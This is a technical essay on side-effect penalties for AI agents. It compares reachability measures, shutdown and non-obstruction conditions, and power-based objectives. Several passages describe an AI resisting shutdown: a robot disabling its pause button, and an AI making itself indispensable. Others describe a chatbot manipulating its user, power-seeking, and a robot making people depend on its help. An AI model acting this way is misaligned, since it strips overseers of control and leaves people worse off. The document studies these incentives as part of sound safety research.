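$$P(z|x,a,\varnothing)=P(z|x,\varnothing,h)\quad\text{for every } z$$

On the left, the AI acts and the person does nothing, and on the right, the person acts and the AI does nothing. The two actions only need to have the same result, so the robot may use a long arm where the person would use a chair. This works if the states describe only the cup, but would fail if they also recorded where the robot and the person are standing.

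Take the person's best policy for reaching a state $y$. In each state, let the AI take the action that matches the one this policy prescribes. Every step then has the same probabilities as it would if the person were acting, so the AI has the same chance as the person of arriving after one step, after two, and so on. If both have the same discount factor, the AI's copy of the policy is worth exactly $R_H(x;y)$. Write $R_A$ for the AI's reachability with the person doing nothing. It is a maximum over all the AI's policies, including the copy, so

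$$R_A(x;y)\ge R_H(x;y)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

This inequality compares two agents in the same state, so it can't be used to tell whose reachability fell further after a change, even if the AI can do at least as much as the person both before and after. A penalty depends on that change, because it compares one agent's position in two states. In each of the following cases, the inequality holds both before and after the robot acts.

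| What the robot does | Goal | Robot's reachability | Person's reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| puts the cup on the high shelf | cup on the table | 1, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| seals a loft that only it could climb into | something stored in the loft | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| breaks a vase that nobody can mend | vase intact | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 |

The inequality does have one useful consequence for side effects. If the AI's reachability for a goal has fallen to 0, the person's must be 0 too. In a world without chance or discounting, every reachability is either 0 or 1. At the baseline, the AI could achieve every goal that the person could. Of the goals the person has lost, the AI's measure therefore includes exactly those that the AI has lost too, so it includes the vase but not the cup.

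### Better repair makes the penalty smaller

The AI's measure of the same damage therefore shrinks as the AI gets better at undoing it. Suppose robots of different ability put a cup on the same high shelf, the goal is to have the cup back on the table, and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that needs ten actions to bring the cup back has a loss of $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. The loss is 0.27 for a robot that needs three actions and 0.10 for one that needs a single action. The person's loss is 1 in every case. The AI's loss also shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable. If a failed attempt would smash the cup, a robot that succeeds half the time has an undiscounted loss of 0.5, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has a loss of 0.01.

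The formula lowers the robot's penalty if the robot could repair the damage, whether or not it does. If a robot that can mend vases breaks one, finishes its task and leaves the pieces on the floor, the owner has lost the vase, but the robot is penalized only for the short delay a repair would involve. An AI that could turn any state of the world into any other would have an undiscounted penalty of 0 for everything it did, including locking people out of their homes.

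Raising $\beta$ with each improvement in the robot would not fix this. Going from ten actions to one cuts the penalty for the shelved cup by a factor of about 6.5, so a designer might multiply $\beta$ by the same factor to compensate. But this would also multiply the penalty for everything the robot still cannot undo. A robot that used to break eggs for an omelette might now refuse, and it would still have no reason to prefer the low shelf.

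### When the two measures agree

The measures are identical if the AI and the person can each match the other's actions and have the same discount factor. The inequality then holds in both directions, so they have the same reachability everywhere and the same losses. Two people of similar height who share a set of tools might nearly meet these conditions, but a robot and a person rarely will.

In practice, the two penalties only have to lead to the same choices. If the person's loss were always three times the robot's, for example, a designer could measure the robot's loss and triple $\beta$. No such factor exists in general, because in the shelves example two plans with the same loss for the robot have very different losses for the person.

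The two measures agree most closely on damage that nobody can undo. Suppose the goals are the three places where an intact cup could be, there is no discounting, and the robot smashes the cup. The robot loses all three goals, so its loss is 1. The person loses only two, a loss of 2/3, because they could never have put the cup on the high shelf. A penalty based on either loss discourages the robot from smashing the cup.

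The person's loss is 2/3 both when the cup is smashed and when the robot puts it on the high shelf, so this measure treats a cup the person can never get down the same as a destroyed one. That is partly right from the person's position, but a tall visitor or the robot could still fetch the intact cup. The robot's loss does distinguish the two cases, at 0 for the shelf and 1 for the smashed cup, which is a reason not to discard the robot's measure altogether.

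A state can be equally reachable for the AI and the person but harder on the person. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that discounting accounts only for the time it takes to reach a state, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step carries a large negative reward. They suggested adding a term for such negative rewards. Suppose a robot moves a heavy box to the cellar, and it and the person would each need two actions to bring the box back. Their losses of reachability are equal, although the person has a bad back. The added term would help only if it used the person's rewards.

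### A parallel from transport geography

Geographers face a similar choice when they measure how many shops, clinics or jobs are within reach. A place-based measure counts the opportunities around a location, usually giving less weight to those further away. Two people who live at the same address therefore get the same score, even if one has a free afternoon and the other has forty minutes between finishing work and picking up a child from school. Only the first has time to visit a clinic twenty-five minutes away.

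Torsten Hägerstrand (1970), in *What About People in Regional Science?*, argued that planners should start from individuals and the constraints on their days. Capability constraints include people's need for sleep and the speed of their transport. Coupling constraints arise because people have to join others or use equipment at certain places and times, for example to work or attend a class. Authority constraints are the rules about who may enter a place and when. In a model of reachability, capability constraints belong in the person's action set and transition probabilities, and authority constraints are preconditions about permission. Coupling constraints are harder to include because the calculation assumes that each agent acts alone.

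Mei-Po Kwan's *Space-Time and Integral Measures of Individual Accessibility* (1998) compares thirty measures of access, using travel diaries from Columbus, Ohio, and a digital map of 10,727 land parcels. Eighteen were conventional measures, based on the number of opportunities and the distance to them. The other twelve counted only what a person could get to in the time between fixed commitments. Kwan found that the two groups captured different aspects of access, and that the time-based measures were better at showing differences between individuals, including between women and men.

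Her study did not involve AI, and it measured the access people had, not how much they had lost through someone else's actions. It is still good evidence that leaving out individual constraints changes the results for real people in a real city, not just in examples designed to show the effect.

### The case for measuring the AI's own abilities

A large practical advantage of the AI-centred measure is that the AI can learn it by acting. The agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained started by assuming that no state could be reached from any other. Whenever an agent stepped from state $u$ to state $v$, the program found every state known to lead to $u$ and every state known to be reachable from $v$. It then connected them through the new step wherever this gave a shorter route than before. This method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but it requires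 no description of anybody else.

The agent can't learn the person's reachability the way it learns its own, because it never takes the person's actions. Klassen and colleagues' planner could protect other agents' goals because the planning problems included a description of every agent's actions.

Researchers also hoped that a general penalty would spare them from specifying human values. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna described work on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment. An AI that turned the earth into paperclips would cause an enormous side effect, and a penalty might prevent this even if nobody could say exactly what people want. The AI probably couldn't undo destruction on that scale, so its own reachability would fall along with everyone else's.

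Krakovna doubted, though, that a measure could be useful without any information about human preferences. She cited an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they may care a great deal if it is special, and the agent cannot tell which it is from the physical change alone. She thought that preferences could enter through the description of states or the weights on them, and that keeping side effects as a separate part of the reward might make the reward easier for people to interpret.

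Her concession reduces the advantage of the AI-centred measure but doesn't eliminate it. Designers would need to know what people care about to use either measure, but only the person-centred measure would also require them to know what people can do.

Turner's argument about power does not require the AI and the person to suffer the same losses. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), starts from the problem that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests. The hope is that if an AI preserves its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals, it will also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. In the thesis, this method, called attainable utility preservation, led agents to act cautiously and keep options open in small gridworlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine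 which cells of a grid live or die.

The off switch shows why random goals might be enough. Suppose people will switch a robot off tonight with probability 0.9, and that it could achieve any of the goals in its penalty tomorrow if it were still on. Disabling the switch raises its chance of achieving each goal from 0.1 to 1, so a penalty that counts gains is 0.9 whichever goals the designer chose. The robot needs no information about the people who want to switch it off or their reasons.

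This is the best argument for measuring the AI, but it depends on penalizing gains in what the AI can reach. Krakovna and colleagues warned that such a penalty can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than a penalty on losses would. For example, a robot that repairs a lift would incur a penalty because it can now reach more floors.

Turner's thesis does not claim to offer a method that reliably prevents power-seeking. Even a reliable method would not prevent harm that brings the AI no power, as with the cup on the high shelf. The robot gains a little by keeping the screwdriver, but a penalty of 0.09 may not make it put the screwdriver back if $\beta$ is low enough for it to pick up tools in its ordinary work. A penalty on the AI's own abilities also gives it no reason to avoid handing control to another machine that does not obey it.

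The hope about random goals also concerns what the AI can do. If the AI stays able to pursue the correct goal, people benefit once they can give it that goal. This plan may be reasonable when the designers expect to correct the system, but it is less helpful to someone whose robot has finished its work and gone to another house, leaving the cup on the shelf.

Measuring only the person's losses would leave a different gap. Suppose a robot copies the key to a house at night and returns the original before morning. The residents can still open every door they could open before, so they have lost nothing by this measure, but the robot can now get in whenever it likes. A designer could therefore combine the AI's gains with the person's losses:

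$$\frac{\beta_A}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}}\max\big(0,\;R_A(s_t;G)-R_A(s'_t;G)\big)+\beta_H\,d_H(s_t;s'_t)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_H$ are separate weights, and $d_H$ is the person's average loss over the goals in $\mathcal{G}$. The penalty covers the high shelf and the broken vase through the person's losses, the copied key through the robot's gains, and the screwdriver through both. Giving the owner the only key to a cupboard incurs no penalty, because it makes the robot less able and the owner more able. The combined penalty still requires a model of the person, and the robot would still incur a penalty for repairing the lift. Setting the residents' loss from the copied key to zero also assumes that the robot will never use its copy to lock them out.

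## How the AI's later behaviour changes what the person can reach

A robot that copies a house key reduces what the residents can reach only if it later uses the copy to lock them out. The doors, keys and residents are the same today whether or not the robot will do this, so the present state alone doesn't determine what the residents can reach. A person's reachability $R_H$ is therefore undefined until the designer specifies $\sigma(a|x)$, the assumed probability that the AI takes action $a$ in state $x$.

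### Four conventions

The simplest convention is that the AI stays idle from now on, as if switched off. Klassen and colleagues' planner uses this convention because the other agents in their setting act only after the AI has finished. A designer can instead set $\sigma$ to the AI's actual policy. Under the worst-case convention, the AI always takes the action that hurts the person's goal most, among those it is free to take. Under the most-helpful convention, it always takes the one that helps most.

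Let $A_A(x)$ be the set of actions that the AI is free to take in state $x$. A promise that the AI cannot break removes actions from this set. The worst-case value is 1 if the goal $G$ already holds, and otherwise

$$R_H^{\text{worst}}(x;G)=\gamma_H\max_{h\in A_H(x)}\ \min_{a\in A_A(x)}\ \sum_z P(z|x,a,h)\,R_H^{\text{worst}}(z;G)$$

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the most-helpful value. The values always come in the same order:

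$$R_H^{\text{worst}}\ \le\ R_H^{\text{actual}}\ \le\ R_H^{\text{helpful}}$$

To see why, suppose first that the person has no steps left. All three values are then 1 if the goal holds and 0 if it does not. With each added step, whatever action the person takes, the actual policy gives an average over the AI's actions, which cannot be lower than the smallest value or higher than the largest. The order therefore holds for any number of steps. The idle value also lies between the extremes if the AI is free to do nothing, but it can be higher or lower than the actual value.

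Suppose the robot has put the cup on the high shelf and the person wants it on the table. The person can ask the robot once to move it there, and the robot grants 95% of requests. Without discounting, the person's reachability is as follows.

| Convention | No promise | Binding promise to grant every request |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Actual policy | 0.95 | 1 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 |
| Most helpful | 1 | 1 |

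With the promise, the worst-case value is higher than the idle value, because the robot is no longer free to stand still when the person asks. Even without a promise, the actual value would rise from 0.95 to 0.9975 if the person could ask again after a refusal and the two attempts were independent. But asking again won't help if the robot refuses because the cup is glass and it never hands down glass.

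The cup was on the table before the robot moved it, so the person's loss for this goal is 1 minus the tabulated figure. Without a promise, the robot's unweighted penalty is 1, 0.05, 1 or 0, depending only on the convention.

The most-helpful convention has the same fault as measuring the AI's own reachability. It takes the maximum over everything the person and the AI could do together, so anything the AI could put right doesn't count as a loss to the person, even if the AI never puts it right.

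Under the idle convention, the shelf counts as a full loss and the copied key as no loss. The worst-case convention does count the key, because the robot can lock the residents out only after making the copy. This convention has a different weakness, which grows with the AI's abilities. If the robot is free to snatch the cup whenever the person reaches for it, the person cannot be sure of moving it from the table to the low shelf. The worst-case value for that goal is then 0 from the start, so the penalty would not count any further harm the robot does to the person. For a very capable AI, the worst-case convention is useful only if something limits what the AI is free to do.

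### What a person can ensure

Computer scientists have a logic for the worst-case convention. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic in 1997 to describe what part of a system can guarantee when it does not control the rest. In its models, every agent chooses an action at each step, and the combination of actions determines the next state. The formula

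$$\langle\langle H\rangle\rangle\,\Diamond\, p$$

means that agent $H$ has a strategy that makes $p$ true sooner or later, whatever all the other agents do. With $\Box$ in place of $\Diamond$, it means that $H$ can keep $p$ true for ever. The double brackets can also hold a group, so $\langle\langle H,A\rangle\rangle\,\Diamond\, p$ means that the person and the AI can bring about $p$ if they work together.

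Suppose each combination of actions has only one possible result and there is no discounting. Under the worst-case convention, the person's reachability for $G$ is then 1 exactly when $\langle\langle H\rangle\rangle\,\Diamond\, G$ is true. Under the most-helpful convention, it is 1 exactly when $\langle\langle H,A\rangle\rangle\,\Diamond\, G$ is true.

A program can check such a formula by working backwards from the goal. For the cup, it starts with a set containing the state in which the cup is on the table. It then adds every state in which the person has an action that leads into the set whatever the robot does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. Without a promise, the robot may refuse a request for the cup, so the program leaves out the state in which the person has asked and the robot has yet to respond. A binding promise rules out refusal, so the program adds that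 state. On the next pass, it also adds the state before the request, because the person can now ensure success by asking.

An agent may be unable to ensure an outcome even though nobody else can be sure of preventing it. Suppose the person and the robot meet in a corridor and step to one side at the same moment, and the person gets past only if they choose different sides. The person can't be sure of getting past, nor can the robot be sure of blocking them. If the person tosses a coin to choose a side, they get past half the time whatever the robot does. The formula for $R_H^{\text{worst}}$ gives 0 here because it assumes the AI chooses after the person. This assumption is too pessimistic for two people in a corridor, but reasonable for a robot that reacts faster than a person can take a step.

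In its basic form, the logic is also all or nothing. The formula for the cup is false whether the robot grants 95% of requests or none. The logic therefore suits everyday help around the house less well than it suits a fire door or an off switch, where anything short of a guarantee is a defect.

### Comparing the AI with its absence

Even a guarantee may be worth less than what the person had without the AI. Turner proposed a condition in 2020 that makes this comparison directly. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals $\mathcal{G}$ if

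$$V_g(\text{on})\ \ge\ V_g(\text{off})\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal{G}$$

Here $V_g(\text{on})$ is the person's attainable utility for goal $g$ with the AI switched on. It is the return they can expect if they follow the policy they would adopt for $g$, whether or not that policy is good, while the AI follows its actual policy. $V_g(\text{off})$ is the same quantity with the AI never switched on. Turner allowed a small tolerance so that a trivial loss would not count as obstruction.

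He illustrated the condition with a game about pancakes, donuts and dogs. If the AI stays off, the person chooses between donuts and dogs. If the person switches it on, the AI chooses one of the three and the person has no further say. An AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs everyone who would rather have one of the other two, and an AI that always chooses dogs obstructs those who would rather have donuts. The AI's policy cannot depend on a goal the AI does not know, so the policy can be non-obstructive for a wide range of goals only if it leaves the outcome partly up to the person.

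The non-obstruction condition can be expressed with the person-centred penalty. The person's loss $d_H$ compares what they can reach under the AI's actual policy with what they could reach if the AI were switched off. If the goals are sets of states and the person acts optimally for each, the AI is non-obstructive exactly when $d_H$ is 0. The robot that grants 95% of requests is obstructive if the cup would otherwise have stayed on the table. If the cup was already on the high shelf when the robot arrived, the robot raises the person's chance of getting it from 0 to 0.95.

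The meaning of "off" is not always clear. If the AI failed to start, its owner would probably restart it or switch on a similar one, so the comparison would be with another AI of the same kind. Turner proposed comparing the AI with what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month. Without the time limit, an AI that killed everyone might count as non-obstructive if some other dangerous system would soon have done so anyway. The condition depends on results, not intentions, so a well-meaning AI would be obstructive if switching it on set off a disaster through a long chain of accidents. Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, so someone has to leave such goals out of $\mathcal{G}$.

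*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction for an AI that people can ask to shut down. Its running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The AI makes a decision, the person asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the AI then makes another decision, which may determine whether it actually shuts down. The paper considers various ways the person's values, and therefore their requests, might change. The AI is non-obstructive if, after each change, its policy gives the person at least as much expected utility as shutting it down would.

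They proved that non-obstruction amounts to two properties. The AI must be obedient, which means that it shuts down whenever the person asks. It must also ensure that the person is vigilant, which means that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they expect to be worse off if the AI continues. An AI has both properties if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that keeps the person vigilant. The properties are sufficient because a vigilant person asks in time and an obedient AI stops, so the person does no worse than with a shutdown. They are necessary because, if the AI might disobey or the person might fail to ask, one can always construct values for which that failure is as bad for the person as one likes.

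An AI that correctly guesses what the person wants may still be obstructive. Carey and Everitt described a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still shuts down whenever the user would be better off without it. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's policy would give an expected utility of $-1$, compared with 0 for shutdown. The chatbot serves the user's current values, but the user can no longer get anything else by asking for it.

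The shutdown comparison has a loophole that Turner's original comparison does not. Suppose a robot puts all of a household's medicines on a high shelf and fetches them reliably. Shutting it down would now cut the household off from its medicines, so letting it continue is better and the robot counts as non-obstructive. But if waiting for the robot takes longer than getting medicines from a bathroom cabinet, the household is worse off than if it had never had the robot. Carey and Everitt knew that an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so they defined a further property, caution, which requires the person's expected utility after a shutdown to be no lower than a neutral level.

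They suggested that attainable utility preservation or a reward for future tasks could make an AI more cautious even if it doesn't know the person's values precisely. Neither would do much to discourage the robot from moving the medicines, because it can still bring them down in a moment. A penalty on the household's losses under the idle convention would discourage this, because it measures what the household can do once the robot has stopped.

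### Promises and the two estimates

The table for the cup assumes the person will certainly ask, but someone who does not know how the robot will respond may not. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed a robot to increase people's power to attain their goals, and gave it two separate estimates of each person's chances of attaining them.

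The cautious estimate belongs to the person in the robot's model. For a single person with goal $G$, the value of taking action $h$ in state $x$ is

$$Q(x,h)=\min_{a\in A_A(x)}\ \sum_z P(z|x,a,h)\,\big(I[z\in G]+\gamma_H V(z)\big)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the next state $z$ achieves the goal and 0 otherwise, and $V(z)$ is what the modelled person can expect from then on. The goal is defined so that the person can achieve it only once, which prevents double counting. The minimum runs over everything the robot has not ruled out by an earlier commitment. From these values, the robot derives a policy $\pi_H$ for the person, who acts partly out of habit and otherwise tends to choose actions with a higher $Q$.

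The robot's own estimate combines this policy for the person with the robot's actual policy $\pi_A$:

$$V^e(x)=\sum_h\pi_H(h|x)\sum_a\pi_A(a|x)\sum_z P(z|x,a,h)\,\big(I[z\in G]+\gamma_H V^e(z)\big)$$

The robot uses this to calculate the person's power. The worst case therefore affects what the robot expects the person to do, but not what it expects to happen as a result of those actions.

Suppose the person can either ask for the cup or walk away. The robot that grants 95% of requests has promised nothing, so the cautious estimate is 0 for both actions. Because the estimates are equal and the modelled person has no habit favouring either action, they ask half the time, and the robot estimates their chance of getting the cup as $0.5\times0.95=0.475$. If the robot promises to grant every request, the cautious estimate is 1 for asking and 0 for walking away. A perfectly rational person then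 always asks, and their chance is 1. The promise raises the share of requests granted only from 95% to 100%, but it more than doubles the person's estimated chance.

Heitzig and Potham worked through a similar case with two buttons. A robot can do task A or task B, and the person may want either. The robot can do one immediately, commit itself to doing A if the person presses button 1 and B if they press button 2, or leave the buttons unexplained. To score the person's power, the robot takes their chance of attaining each goal, applies an exponent greater than 1, and adds up the results. Their experiment used an exponent of 2, so two goals the person is certain to attain count for more than four goals they each have a 50% chance of attaining.

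If the robot does task A at once, the score is $1^2+0^2=1$. If it commits to obeying the buttons and the person always presses the right one, the score is $1^2+1^2=2$. If it plans to obey the buttons but doesn't tell the person, both buttons look worthless in the worst case, so the person presses one at random and the score is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. A secret plan to obey is therefore worse than doing one of the tasks without asking. If the person presses the right button with probability $p$, a commitment scores $2p^2$, which is better than either alternative when $p>1/\sqrt2$, or about 71%.

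Heitzig and Potham chose the minimum for the incentive it creates, not for realism. Ruling out an action can raise a minimum but never lower it, so the robot has a reason to make promises without having to guess what the person wants. They proved that committing to its best plan immediately is optimal for the robot if both sides are perfectly rational, there is only one person, and the robot can commit to any plan at the outset. In practice, the robot could hardly explain a complicated plan in full, so they suggested that a robot with a few buttons should sort the person's possible goals into one group per button and label each button with the plan that serves its group best.

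In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham dropped the built-in minimum and took the model of human behaviour as given. People in the model do not see the robot's policy, but they can adapt to what the robot has done before, because its past actions are part of the state. The robot still has an incentive to make commitments if the person is perfectly rational and thinks that the robot might take any action it has not ruled out. These changes simplify the objective and allow for more realistic people, but more depends on the model supplied. If the modelled people already trust the robot completely, they learn nothing from a promise, so the robot has no incentive to make one.

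Both versions assume that a commitment is binding. In the model, the robot cannot break a promise because the action that would break it is no longer available. A real robot's promise is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it, and that mechanism has to keep working after software updates.

### Help that the AI can withdraw

It is harder to decide whether to count help that comes without such a guarantee. Nearly everything people can do depends on someone who could stop helping. A wheelchair user can get to the fourth floor because a company maintains the lift, and few people would say the possibility of a strike at the company means she can't. Ignoring an AI's help also weakens the AI's incentive to be reliable. Under the idle convention, the robot gets the same penalty for using the high shelf whether it will fetch the cup every time or never. A designer who wants a reliable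 helper would want the measure to distinguish between these cases.

On the other hand, a person who can get the cup only when the robot agrees has to stay on good terms with the robot. A figure of 0.95 may also be an average over ordinary days, and the robot may still refuse on the one day when it matters. And the robot may break down, or its maker may discontinue it.

Counting the AI's help as part of a person's power can also give the AI a reason to resist being switched off, because the person loses power when the AI stops. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged that a robot that considers itself very empowering might disable its own pause button. In their 2026 analysis, the robot usually disables a button that would destroy it. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to press one of the buttons or its help adds too much to the person's power. A household that relies on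 its robot for everything would therefore be the most likely to find the pause button disabled.

One proposed partial remedy is to make the AI assume that it may later start acting at random, or even minimizing people's power. Suppose the robot assumes a 10% chance that it will be hostile by the time the person asks for the cup. The person's reachability then falls from 0.95 to $0.9\times0.95$, or about 0.86, which is a weighted average of the actual value, 0.95, and the worst-case value, 0. This gives the robot some reason to leave things where people can get them on their own, but the weight is a matter of judgement.

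The main difference between the lift company and the robot is that other people can hold the company to its duties or replace it. This suggests counting an AI's help in full if someone else can enforce it. For everything else, a designer could use the lower of the idle and actual values. The unpromised help with the cup would then count as 0, and so would access to the house if the robot is going to lock the residents out. This rule would be too strict for a robot nurse, because much of what it does for a patient is useful only while it keeps doing it, but it has little downside for a robot choosing between two shelves.

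### A penalty that depends on the policy it shapes

Using the AI's actual policy is circular. The penalty for putting the cup on the high shelf depends on whether the robot will later fetch it. That depends on the policy the robot learns, which the penalty helps determine.

If the task has a last step and no state can recur, backward induction solves the problem. It works from the last decision back to the first, so the robot's later choices are already known when they are needed. Suppose the robot gets 0.1 more reward for the high shelf than for the low one, loses 0.2 for fetching the cup, and $\beta$ is 1. The person wants the cup on the table and will ask for it if they cannot reach it.

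1. At the last decision, the person has asked and the robot can fetch the cup or do nothing. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty. Fetching costs 0.2 and earns nothing, so the robot refuses.
2. The person's reachability with the cup on the high shelf is therefore 0. On the low shelf it is 1, because the person can fetch the cup without help.
3. At the first decision, the high shelf earns an extra 0.1 and incurs a penalty of 1. The robot uses the low shelf.

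Rewarding a robot for helping can give it a reason to make people need help. The result changes if the designer also rewards the robot with 0.3 for every request it grants. The robot now gains 0.1 by fetching the cup, so it will fetch it, and using the high shelf incurs no penalty. It uses the high shelf, and would do so even if that shelf were no nearer, because it gains each time someone has to ask.

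A household has no last step, and the cup can return to the same shelf any number of times, so the equations have to hold for all states at once and may have more than one solution. Heitzig and Potham found multiple solutions even in a world where the robot does nothing. In that world, a person in a good state can stay there and collect a reward at every step, or leave permanently. The modelled person tends to choose the better action but sometimes makes mistakes. For one level of rationality, the equations have solutions in which the person stays about 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. If the person expects to leave by mistake soon anyway, they have little to gain by staying, so they take less care to stay and become more likely to leave, as they expected.

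The cautious estimate removes part of the circularity between the robot's policy and the person's behaviour. Because the estimate depends on what the robot is free to do rather than what it plans to do, a program can calculate the person's behaviour first and the robot's policy afterwards. The robot's policy and its own estimate of the person's chances still depend on each other, and Heitzig and Potham were less certain that a learning program would settle on a stable answer for these two. Their 2026 paper restricts the theory to finite worlds in which no state recurs. It describes the dependence of the robot's reward on its own policy as a case of performative reinforcement learning, in which an agent's policy changes the rewards and environment it faces.

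The idle and worst-case conventions avoid this circularity because neither depends on the AI's policy. With either one, the penalty stays fixed during training, but it will not correctly measure any help or harm that the AI's later behaviour actually brings.

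## What the person can reach given what they know

So far, the person in the formulas has chosen every action with full knowledge of the state. Suppose instead that a robot files a document away while its owner is out. The owner can open the right drawer as easily as before, but may run out of time before finding it. "She can get the document" could then mean any of three things:

1. Some sequence of her actions leads to the document.
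2. She knows that some sequence of her actions leads to it.
3. She knows a particular sequence that leads to it.

Reachability, as used so far, depends only on whether some sequence of actions would get the owner the document. To get it on purpose, the owner has to know a specific sequence that works.

### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing the plan

Logicians ran into this difference when they added knowledge to alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what an agent can ensure. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) showed that an agent can know that it has a suitable strategy without knowing what the strategy is. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrated this in *Constructive Knowledge* with a robber standing at a safe in a bank vault. If he types a wrong code, the vault door shuts and traps him. He knows that some five-digit code will open the safe, so he knows that a successful strategy exists,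 but he can't open the safe because he doesn't know the code.

An earlier logic of ability and knowledge gives the wrong result here because it allows any rule from states to actions as a strategy, including "type 00000 if the code is 00000, type 00001 if the code is 00001, and so on". The robber can't follow this rule because all of these states look the same to him. Many logicians therefore allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in states that the agent can't tell apart. But "type 23087 whatever the code is" is also uniform, and it works if the code is 23087. The robber therefore needs one strategy that works in every state he can't rule out.

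The notation $x'\sim x$ means that the person cannot tell $x'$ from the actual state $x$, and $W(\pi,x)$ means that the uniform policy $\pi$ achieves the goal from $x$.

| Claim | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Some plan works | $\exists\pi\; W(\pi,x)$ |
| The person knows that some plan works | $\forall x'\sim x\;\exists\pi\; W(\pi,x')$ |
| The person knows a plan that works | $\exists\pi\;\forall x'\sim x\; W(\pi,x')$ |

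The last two rows differ only in the order of "for every state" and "there is a plan". If the person knows only that some plan works, the plan that works can differ from state to state. Logicians call this knowledge *de dicto*, and they call knowledge of a particular plan *de re*. A plan can also work without the person knowing that any plan does. For example, a spare key may be under the mat when the person isn't sure there is a spare key.

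Other papers use different names for the same distinction. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) contrasts objective winning, where a strategy works from the actual starting point, with subjective winning, where the agents also know that it works. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) uses the terms weak and strong uniformity.

One agent can know a plan that another carries out. Jamroga and Ågotnes gave the example of a company that hires consultants to work out a production strategy, which its own staff then follow. A robot that has tidied a house is like the consultants. It knows a plan the owner could use to get the document, and she will know it too if the robot tells her.

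Adding knowledge makes these questions much harder to compute. With full information, the time needed to check a formula is proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula. For more than three agents with imperfect information and perfect memory, the problem is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every case. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* proves that it becomes decidable in a logic where a resource keeps running down. Jamroga and Ågotnes gave their agents no memory, but someone searching closed drawers needs to remember which ones they have tried.

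### Policies that depend on observations

Even with knowledge added, the logic is still all or nothing, but a penalty needs a number. Let $o$ be the person's history, which contains everything they have observed and done so far. A policy $\pi$ that chooses actions from $o$ is automatically uniform, because it has nothing else to go on. Let

$$V_G^{\pi}(o,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_H^{\,N}\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps to the goal $G$ if the world is in state $x$ and a person with history $o$ follows $\pi$. As before, this requires an assumption about what the AI does meanwhile. If $b(x|o)$ is the probability that the person gives to state $x$, their knowledge-limited reachability is

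$$R_K(o;G)=\max_{\pi}\ \sum_x b(x|o)\,V_G^{\pi}(o,x)$$

A person who could see the state would choose the best policy for each state separately. Averaged over the same probabilities, their reachability would be

$$\sum_x b(x|o)\,\max_{\pi}\,V_G^{\pi}(o,x)$$

The average with full information is never lower than $R_K$, because no single policy can do better in a state than the best policy for that state. The two quantities differ in the order of the maximum and the average, just as the two statements in the logic differ in the order of "there is a plan" and "for every state". In a world without chance or discounting, the average with full information is 1 if the person knows that some plan works, and $R_K$ is 1 if they know a specific plan that works.

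### A document in one of eight drawers

Suppose the owner knows that the document is in her desk drawer. The robot moves it to a cabinet with eight drawers. She learns that it is in the cabinet, but as far as she knows, it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. She has time to open three drawers, the robot stays idle while she searches, and there is no discounting.

She could open the right drawer first, whichever one it is, so her full-information reachability is still 1. But any plan she can follow without knowing which drawer the document is in opens at most three of the eight drawers, so it finds the document in at most three of the eight possible cases. Her knowledge-limited reachability has fallen from 1 to 3/8.

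| What the owner knows | Full-information reachability | Knowledge-limited reachability |
|---|---|---|
| it is in the desk drawer | 1 | 1 |
| it is somewhere in the cabinet | 1 | 3/8 |
| it is in one of the four drawers on the left | 1 | 3/4 |
| it is in one of the top three drawers | 1 | 1 |
| it is in the third drawer from the top | 1 | 1 |

For moving the document, a penalty on full-information losses is 0. A penalty on the robot's own losses is also 0, because the robot can put the document back. A penalty on losses of $R_K$ is 5/8. If the robot tells her which drawer to open, her reachability returns to 1 even though the document stays where it is. Telling her that it is in one of the top three drawers would also be enough, because she would then know a plan that works without knowing which of the three holds it.

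She can benefit from the robot's advice about the drawer without trusting it much. If she thinks the drawer it names is at least as likely as any other to be the right one, she can try it first. Acting on advice about the safe's code would require far more trust, because a wrong code traps whoever enters it. Without advice, the robber's knowledge-limited reachability is 1/100,000.

If the owner has time to open all eight drawers, she is certain to find the document, and having to search only delays her. If each opening discounts the goal by a factor of 0.9, her reachability falls from 0.9 when she knows the drawer to about 0.64 when she has to search.

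The robot's penalty also depends on what she saw. If she watched the robot file the document, the same movement does not reduce what she can reach. The baseline therefore has to include what she would have known if the robot had done nothing, as well as where things would have been. Calculating both kinds of loss is useful because they need different remedies. If only $R_K$ has fallen, information is enough to restore it. If full-information reachability has fallen too, as with the cup on the high shelf, somebody has to move something or provide a tool.

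### Epistemic side effects

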